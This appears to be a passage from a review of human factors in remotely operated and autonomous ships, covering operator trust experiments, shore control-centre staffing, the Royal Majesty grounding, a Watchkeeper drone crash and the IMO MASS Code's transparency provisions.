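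All seven asked for a function that would fast-forward the encounter and show how it would end. Four wanted to know which rules the system was applying and why it assessed the manoeuvre as correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of preference. All seven thought the system should show how it had formed its picture of the situation.

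In the individual ratings, students who found the suggestions easier to understand tended to trust the system more (a correlation of about 0.66), but those who better understood how it built its picture trusted it slightly less (about −0.3). With so few participants, either correlation could be due to chance. The paper does not report how often the students accepted the poor suggestions, so their trust ratings cannot be compared with what they did.

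### Slight trust and a drifting position

The University of Plymouth's study allows such a comparison, at least for whole groups. *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, by Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, describes a one-day workshop with 60 navigation students, who filled in a questionnaire, discussed remote operation in groups of five or six, and took part in two exercises on a simulated bridge.

In the questionnaire, 82.5% said they slightly trusted their navigation systems, and 12.5% said they strongly trusted them. In the first exercise, the researchers made the ship's satellite position drift by 300 metres every two minutes. The students took an average of eight minutes to notice, by which time the position was wrong by 1.2 kilometres. The radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart, though the students may have had to switch on the radar overlay to see this. Palbar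 Misas and colleagues conclude that many participants were "subconsciously inclined" to trust systems that they knew could be compromised.

Later work, including Lynch's thesis, repeats this contrast between slight trust and long reliance, but the original study supports it only loosely. The students rated their trust individually but stood watch in groups, so the results don't show whether those who reported slight trust were the slow ones. The percentages are also impossible with 60 answers but fit 40 exactly, so perhaps a third of the students did not answer. Slight trust is a reasonable attitude towards a satellite receiver that is nearly always right, and someone can hold it without checking the position every minute. The students may have kept using the wrong position because they had not noticed the drift, however much they trusted the equipment.

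Experience made a large difference. When serving navigators later tried the same exercise, the senior ones noticed the drift almost at once and took about 15 seconds to confirm and report it. They knew which second source to check and then fixed the ship's position by radar, while several groups of students had not thought of the radar or the gyrocompass. Yet a third of the experienced group had said that they strongly trusted their systems, a higher share than among the students. The group was probably very small, but its results are another reason not to predict people's vigilance from their trust ratings.

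In the second exercise, the ship suddenly lost rudder and engine control on the way into harbour, and the students noticed within seconds. They were on a simulated bridge, but operators in a remote centre would probably also notice this failure sooner than the first. A violent swing to port is obvious even on a screen, while a position that drifts by 2.5 metres a second looks normal until someone compares it with another source.

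In the discussions, the students said they expected to miss sound, smell and touch, and the chance to go and check the engine or cargo. They were unsure whether they could trust the technology that would "replace their senses". They also worried about having to keep track of several ships for commercial reasons, and feared that remote control might feel too much like a game.

### Trust that changes during an encounter

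A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss a brief loss of trust or a brief peak in workload. *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency* (Song, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, therefore treats trust as something that changes during collision avoidance. Song is concerned that operators who trust the ship too little will intervene when they don't need to. The thesis combines an experiment that collected trust data with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities by probabilities. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) present the work in a journal article, *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*.

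A simple example with invented numbers shows how such a network can work. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an operator's trust is high as the container ship approaches another vessel. The software turns later than the operator would have. Operators with high trust take over in 10% of such cases, and those with low trust in 60%. If this operator takes over, the chance that trust was high falls to

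$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.4$$

or 40%. The model can repeat this update at each event. Its weakness is that people take over for other reasons. An operator who trusts the software completely might do so after seeing a kayak on camera that the sensors had missed. If the model leaves out what the operator can see, it will mistake good awareness for low trust.

### Stated needs and measured effects

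Some of the things that people ask for have done well in experiments and others have not.

| What people ask for | Who asked | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| A preview of how the encounter will end | All seven of Madsen's students | In later simulator trials, participants preferred displays that helped them project ahead, but awareness did not improve at every level and decisions tended to become passive |
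| The reason for a manoeuvre | Four of Madsen's students; one quote in Lynch's interviews | 34 navigators understood the situation better with the system's reasoning, without more workload, but read more slowly |
| A second source to check against | Lynch's operators | In a convoy task, reasons helped people reject bad advice when they could probably check them against other messages |
| The age of the data | Lynch's operators | In the same task, adding the age of the information undid much of that benefit |
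| Fewer and clearer alarms | Man and Persson's engineers | A takeover warning helped ferry supervisors who were short of time |
| Substitutes for sound and motion | Lynch's operators, Man and Persson's engineers, the Plymouth students | No direct comparison with a ship's bridge |

The request for a second source has the best support, because it comes from people who have done the job and fits both the convoy results and the Plymouth exercise. The preview is the most popular request, but it had one of the weaker results when tested. Almost no one has tested substitutes for ship sense, although nearly every group mentions losing it. Where a requested feature tested poorly, the experiment may have used a poor version of what people wanted.

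### Why people ask for information that does not help

People can ask for more information in an interview without spending the time it would take to read it on watch. Suppose a label takes three seconds to read and changes the operator's decision in one encounter out of 200. The operator spends ten minutes reading for each decision the label changes. That time is well spent if the label prevents a collision, but not if it delays a takeover in the other 199 encounters. People who picture the one encounter will ask for the label, and interviewers rarely ask what they would remove from the screen to make room for it.

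People also like displays that make the work feel easier, such as previews, even if the effort saved was helping them stay aware of the situation. An officer who may have to answer for a collision has good reason to want an explanation that would not change the decision, because it helps to justify the decision later.

People can describe what they look at more easily than how they use it. In Lynch's interviews on decision-making, more than half of the coded passages concerned information in the operator's surroundings, such as displays and equipment. Only 15% concerned the experience and expectations that people use to interpret it, although Lynch had asked more questions about these. Lynch's explanation is that such mental models often work unconsciously. A navigator may ask for a sharper camera without realising that on the bridge they judged a ship's movement by watching it against a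 window frame.

Researchers could get more useful answers by making operators wait briefly for information. In a simulator, each requested item could sit behind a button that takes a few seconds to open. Researchers would record which items operators opened and whether their decisions improved when they did. If everyone requests an item but nobody opens it, it could stay off the main screen, unless operators need it before they know that anything is wrong.

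### Asking about a job that hardly exists

Most of these respondents had never worked in a remote operation centre. Few centres exist, many uncrewed vessels are prototypes, and crewed ships still employ most people with the relevant skills. Researchers therefore recruit at maritime academies and on ferries or, as Lynch did, also include people who know the technology from developing and testing it.

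Captains who imagine working ashore compare it with being on the bridge, so they think first of the missing view, sound and motion. They have no memory of supervising six ships through a quiet night, and can only guess how bored or confused they would be. Surveys of seafarers may therefore overstate the problems of distance relative to those of divided attention. They could also overstate the problems of distance because seafarers rely on some of what the bridge provides out of habit, and a new operator could learn to do without it.

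Experience ashore will not make self-reports fully reliable either. New operators may not have seen a serious failure, and long-serving ones may have stopped noticing the alarms. One of Lynch's participants said that when an alarm is always on, people get "lulled" into assuming it's fine, and nobody checks whether the hatch is really closed.

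## Evidence from working control centres and accidents

Some companies already run vessels from shore, but their published accounts describe how they organise the work without assessing how well their operators do it. Accident investigators give minute-by-minute detail, but only about a few occasions when people failed.

### Who runs what from shore

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (May 2026) described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as still limited, though a growing number were completing successful trials. The Norwegian electric cargo ship *Marit*, one of the best-known examples, was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* reported that in July 2026 it still carried two people, who could take control while the ship awaited final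 approval.

Survey companies have gone further, perhaps because their vessels are small and carry no cargo. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at Ocean Infinity, describes several uncrewed vessels that the company uses to watch a coast in the Middle East. The OMS Group opened a centre for long-range survey vessels in September, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

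| Vessels | People on board | Staffing ashore, as the companies and developers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| *Marit*, Oslofjord | Two, until final approval | One crew should eventually oversee several ships |
| *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that inspects the seabed | None | A shore crew with a full overview of the vessel |
| Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance vessels, Middle East | None | A "small onshore team" for several vessels |
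| OMS's vessels for surveying cable routes | None | Master mariners who keep a continuous watch |

Neither Haagensen nor OMS says how many vessels each operator handles, so a small team for several vessels could mean one person for each vessel or one for five. OMS demonstrated how its centre could support vessels in different places in future, but this is more a plan than a record of operations. The centre also passed an inspection against a contractors' association's recommended practice. This suggests that the company has procedures and suitable equipment, but it doesn't show how quickly an operator would notice a sensor fault at night.

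*Marit*'s trials can test the software and the data link, but the two crew members on board will make the operator's job look easier than it will be on a crewless voyage. If one of them smells burning insulation and calls the centre, the operator gets a warning that they would not get without a crew.

Kongsberg Maritime, which makes control systems for such ships, is developing screens for supervising several at once. In normal operation the crew ashore sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give the kind of overview that operators of *Reach Remote 1* have now. If several ships need help at the same time, another crew takes responsibility for some of them.

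This is a reasonable way to limit workload, but by design it hides information until the software detects that the operator needs it. As with Porathe's alarm screen, the full overview never opens if the software misses the problem. The second crew would also start as uninformed as the captain in the MUNIN trials.

Haagensen acknowledges that working from shore is in many ways more demanding. Operators have to make decisions from integrated data instead of direct observation, and the company has to plan in advance how to recover a vessel that nobody can reach quickly. Haagensen thinks a small team can oversee several vessels only if the flow of data and the way people make decisions support it. The article gives no measurements to show whether Ocean Infinity meets this condition.

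### What operating records could add

Lynch's interviews and Man and Persson's visits to ferries and centres both drew on working operations, but they collected accounts and observations rather than awareness scores or timed takeovers. The lack of experience with remote operation centres has also concerned regulators. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records one delegation's objection that too little was known about how these centres perform to decide whether one could count as an extension of a ship's bridge.

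A company might point to its safety record instead. If it has completed $n$ voyages without an accident, and the risk is the same on each, the highest accident rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is roughly

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 crossings without an accident, the true accident rate could still be one in 100 crossings. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 crossings without an accident, and a major software update might force it to restart the count.

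Takeovers are more common than accidents, so a centre could learn from them sooner. For each one, it could record when the alarm sounded, when the operator gave the first command and how close the ship came to another vessel. The number of takeovers means little by itself, because an operator who never takes over may have excellent software or may have stopped paying attention. To find out which, the centre would have to replay a sample of voyages, including quiet ones, and look for moments when the operator should have stepped in but didn't.

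Such records would still not show what the operator understood. Instead of using SAGAT, a colleague could occasionally ask the operator a question during a quiet spell, such as which vessel will pass closest in the next ten minutes. Sensor recordings would later show whether the answer was right.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The best-documented case of a crew failing to notice that a navigation system had stopped performing a function happened on a fully crewed ship. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

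The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had worked loose. The GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The signal returned briefly, but the receiver used dead reckoning for about the last 33 hours of the voyage. Its estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest.

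The receiver did signal the change, with wristwatch-like chirps lasting one second in total. Its screen, three inches high and three and a half wide, then continuously showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The installers could have wired it to a louder alarm, but nobody had. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. They plotted positions from this receiver on the chart every hour, so they apparently read the coordinates and overlooked the letters.

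The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check that mark. Its designers had expected a receiver without a signal to send blanks or to stop transmitting. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimate as though it were a satellite position, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship following its planned track.

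An alarm should have caught this. The autopilot kept its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Let $\mathbf{p}_0$ be the last good position, $\mathbf{u}$ the velocity according to the ship's instruments, $\mathbf{d}$ the drift that they missed and $t$ the time since the signal failed. In simplified form, the three positions were

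$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{ship}} = \mathbf{p}_0 + (\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{d})\,t, \qquad \mathbf{p}_{\text{receiver}} = \mathbf{p}_0 + \mathbf{u}\,t, \qquad \mathbf{p}_{\text{autopilot}} = \mathbf{p}_0 + \mathbf{u}\,t$$

The receiver and the autopilot used the same compass and speed log, so their position estimates had the same error and matched. The alarm did not sound while the true error, $\mathbf{d}\,t$, grew at about half a knot, passing 200 metres after 13 minutes.

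The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. Near Bermuda, the two systems could normally disagree by up to a mile, so an officer comparing them would have needed about two hours to be sure that something was wrong. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. If the drift was steady, the real error by then was about 14 miles. His testimony is hard to accept, because Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding and investigators found no sign of a fault in it. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

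As the ship approached the coast, it also passed several signs that had nothing to do with GPS.

| Time on 10 June | What there was to notice | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one | Took it for the right buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
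| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | Told the master that he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
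| 22:20 | The ship veered to port and then sharply to starboard | Switched to manual steering. The ship grounded five minutes later |

Two settings removed further warnings. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it had been left at zero, the harbour setting. At the usual setting, it might have given 40 minutes' warning. The only radar in use was on its six-mile range. When the master ran to the bridge and set the other radar to 12 miles, Nantucket appeared at once, less than 10 miles away.

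By the definition used here, the two letters on the receiver were a transparency gap, because the information was on the bridge for 33 hours in a form that three watch officers and the master did not use. Earlier failures of the GPS signal on the same ship support this reading. They usually lasted a few minutes, during which the radar map jumped about and the 200-metre alarm usually sounded. The officers noticed these failures and had a routine for them. The NTSB suggests that they had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and no longer watched for the letters. Officers on this ship therefore noticed a loss of signal when the alarm or the radar map made it obvious, but missed it when those signs were absent. This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, though it wasn't one.

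The GPS display does not explain everything. The second officer ignored three reports from people looking out of the window and gave the master false information about a buoy. The NTSB's list of probable causes includes his failure to act, the officers' over-reliance on automation, the company's poor training and faults in the design of the bridge system. The NTSB (1997) also blamed "error-inducing deficiencies" in that design and an inefficient layout of the displays in its safety recommendation letter. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the investigators concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic seamanship. That is unfair, because the NTSB's report criticises the watchkeeping at length, but both sides accept the same events, which do not settle how much weight each cause deserves.

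The officers were on board and had only one ship to look after, so neither distance nor divided attention can explain the grounding. An operator ashore could face the same hidden change of mode with fewer chances to discover it, because there would be no lookout on board to report red lights or breaking water. The drift would also be harder to spot than the one in the Plymouth exercise, which was about ten times as fast.

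### A drone that had not landed

In 2018, a British military crew on the ground lost track of their drone's mode within a few seconds, and the drone crashed. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues used the official investigation to look for lessons for remotely operated ships.

The Watchkeeper, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, was landing in a gusty crosswind at West Wales Airport on a training flight. Two pilots sat in the ground control station, with an instructor, a spare pilot and a person keeping the log. The aircraft touched the runway, but its automatic landing system did not sense the contact. As designed, it then abandoned the landing and climbed away for another attempt.

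Meanwhile the aircraft had drifted off the runway. The crew saw grass on the video feed and thought it had landed there. One pilot pressed the button to abort the landing about four seconds after the software had aborted it (the paper also gives two seconds), and the aircraft did not respond. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft, by then about 40 feet up, glided across a road and hit a tree.

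The pilots' main display correctly showed an alert that the landing system had aborted, and the flight mode, altitude and rate of climb were all consistent with this. But the alert was inconspicuous, and the crew were watching the video. The camera had turned to face backwards, as it always did before landing to protect the lens, so they had a partial view of grass that seemed to be still.

Lynch and colleagues analysed the crew's decisions with the perceptual cycle model, in which people's expectations direct what they look at, and what they see then confirms or changes those expectations. Each decision made sense given the crew's belief that the aircraft was on the ground. They expected a landing, air traffic control told them that the aircraft had touched down, and aircraft had strayed from the centreline at this airport before. They also knew from trials that a Watchkeeper slows down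 quickly on grass, so they believed they had to cut the engine at once.

The crew's failed command to abort may have been another missed opportunity to inform them. A reply such as "already climbing" would have corrected the pilot's belief that the aircraft was running across the grass. Without one, the pilot had one more reason to switch off the engine.

In both the grounding and the crash, a small indicator showed the true mode, while a more convincing picture, the radar map or the video, matched what people already believed. Distance probably made the situation worse for the drone's crew, since a pilot on board would have felt the climb. Five people were attending to one aircraft, so the number of vehicles was not the problem. The extra people did not help, and the spare pilot also called for the engine cut.

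Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent alert, perhaps with sound, and better training in when to use the video. They even raise the possibility of switching the video off during landing, since it was meant for reconnaissance. Designers of remote operation centres should be careful about switching video off, because operators often ask for more camera coverage and because video can help them. Lynch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Osga and McWilliams in which video and sound improved people's performance with an uncrewed vessel, although a rear-facing camera could distract them. For ships, it may be better to show the software's current mode on the video itself, where the operator is already looking.

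The analysis has some limits. Lynch and colleagues worked from the investigators' report with four experts, and built a second model of what the crew should have done. Knowing how the flight ended makes it easier to see which display mattered. Ships also move more slowly than aircraft, so six-second decisions should be rare, except perhaps while berthing. But a ship takes a long time to turn or stop, so its operator has to make the right decision earlier.

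### What accidents leave out

Uncrewed vessels have had mishaps too, such as the buoy strikes that some of Lynch's interviewees described. Their recollections are useful but lack the kind of timeline that investigators assembled for the *Royal Majesty*. To build one for an uncrewed vessel, investigators would need recordings from the ship and from the operator's screens, with clocks matched to within a second or so. Otherwise they could not tell whether a warning came too late or the operator overlooked it.

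Even a perfect accident investigation cannot establish how often a transparency gap does harm, because accident files leave out the ships whose officers saw the letters "DR", checked Loran-C and arrived safely. Suppose GPS receivers quietly switch to dead reckoning on 1,000 voyages, and one ship runs aground. The accident file would be the same whether officers missed the change on ten voyages or on 990. If they missed it on ten, one missed change in ten ended in a grounding. If they missed it on 990, and luck or good visibility saved the other ships, the rate was one in 990.

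Case reports are much better at showing how a safeguard can fail. The 200-metre alarm did not work because it compared two estimates that came from the same instruments. The hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* looked like an independent check but repeated the receiver's error on paper. Even without statistics, it is clear that this will happen again wherever a check shares its inputs with the thing it is checking. An engineer designing a remote operation centre could go through each alarm and identify which sensors it depends on.

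### What the MASS Code says operators should know

IMO adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO intends to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the provisions and report what they learn in what IMO calls an experience-building phase.

Several provisions of the code, as published by IMO, deal with the information that reaches an operator ashore:

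| Subject | What the code calls for |
|---|---|
| Data link | The operator can tell what state the connection to the ship is in |
| Control | The operator knows which systems are controllable and who has control. Two locations cannot have control at once |
| Limits | The operator knows when the ship or the centre leaves the conditions in which the ship can operate safely |
| Navigation software | The software makes its information and analysis accessible "as necessary" |
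| Alerts | Each alert tells the operator enough to understand the consequences and choose a response |
| Takeover | The operator has "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness |

The code's provisions cover many of the gaps that hazard analysts identified, including uncertainty about who is steering. But they use vague words such as "ample" and "sufficient", and the code doesn't set a takeover time in minutes or a minimum score on a test of awareness. The government that approves the ship has to judge, with the company, whether a particular display is good enough. The code says that remote operators should take part in validating systems in realistic scenarios, which would be a good opportunity to measure takeover times and awareness.

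Its provisions on transparency are thin. One sentence says designers should maintain transparency in how systems operate and make decisions. Another section says software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but goes on to describe auditable methods and staff who understand the technology. A company might satisfy much of this with good documentation and training. An operator could then know in general how the planner works and still not see why it is turning the ship at a given moment. The separate requirement for accurate, timely and unambiguous information is more useful to someone on watch.

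The *Royal Majesty* is a good test of the code's wording. Under the code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is still working within its design limits, and a failure that affects the ship's functions should raise an alert. The ship's autopilot would have failed the first requirement because it could not distinguish an estimated position from a satellite one. The receiver's chirp and two letters might have counted as an alert, but they gave the officers no information about the consequences.

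The code sets procedures for operating several ships but doesn't limit their number. Each ship needs its own document setting out the minimum staff, and a centre with several ships needs an overall plan for its watches. Adding a second ship to a centre whose operators are approved for one may require reviewing the assumptions. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. This would keep an alarm on one ship from taking up time meant for the others, provided the centre has spare staff.

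Under the code, anyone taking over a watch or command should also have enough time to understand the situation first. This may conflict with plans to pass a ship to another crew when several ships are in trouble, since that is when time is shortest. A centre could reduce the conflict by having the second crew follow the ships in advance, but that would reduce the staff savings.

Many of the vessels now run from shore are outside the code's direct scope. The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main safety convention, whose general provisions cover international voyages and mostly ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. *Marit* crosses a Norwegian fjord, and *Reach Remote 1* is only 24 metres long. IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, but passenger ferries are not included.

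IMO's safety committee also postponed a Saudi Arabian proposal to add provisions on how people and automation interact, and will consider it during the experience-building phase. The code's rules on records could help with that work. Under the code, ships and centres should log enough to reconstruct a voyage, including remote commands and the software's decisions, and give the data to governments and investigators on request. They have to keep the data for only 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a collision, but a researcher studying a year of ordinary takeovers would have to arrange in advance for companies to save it.
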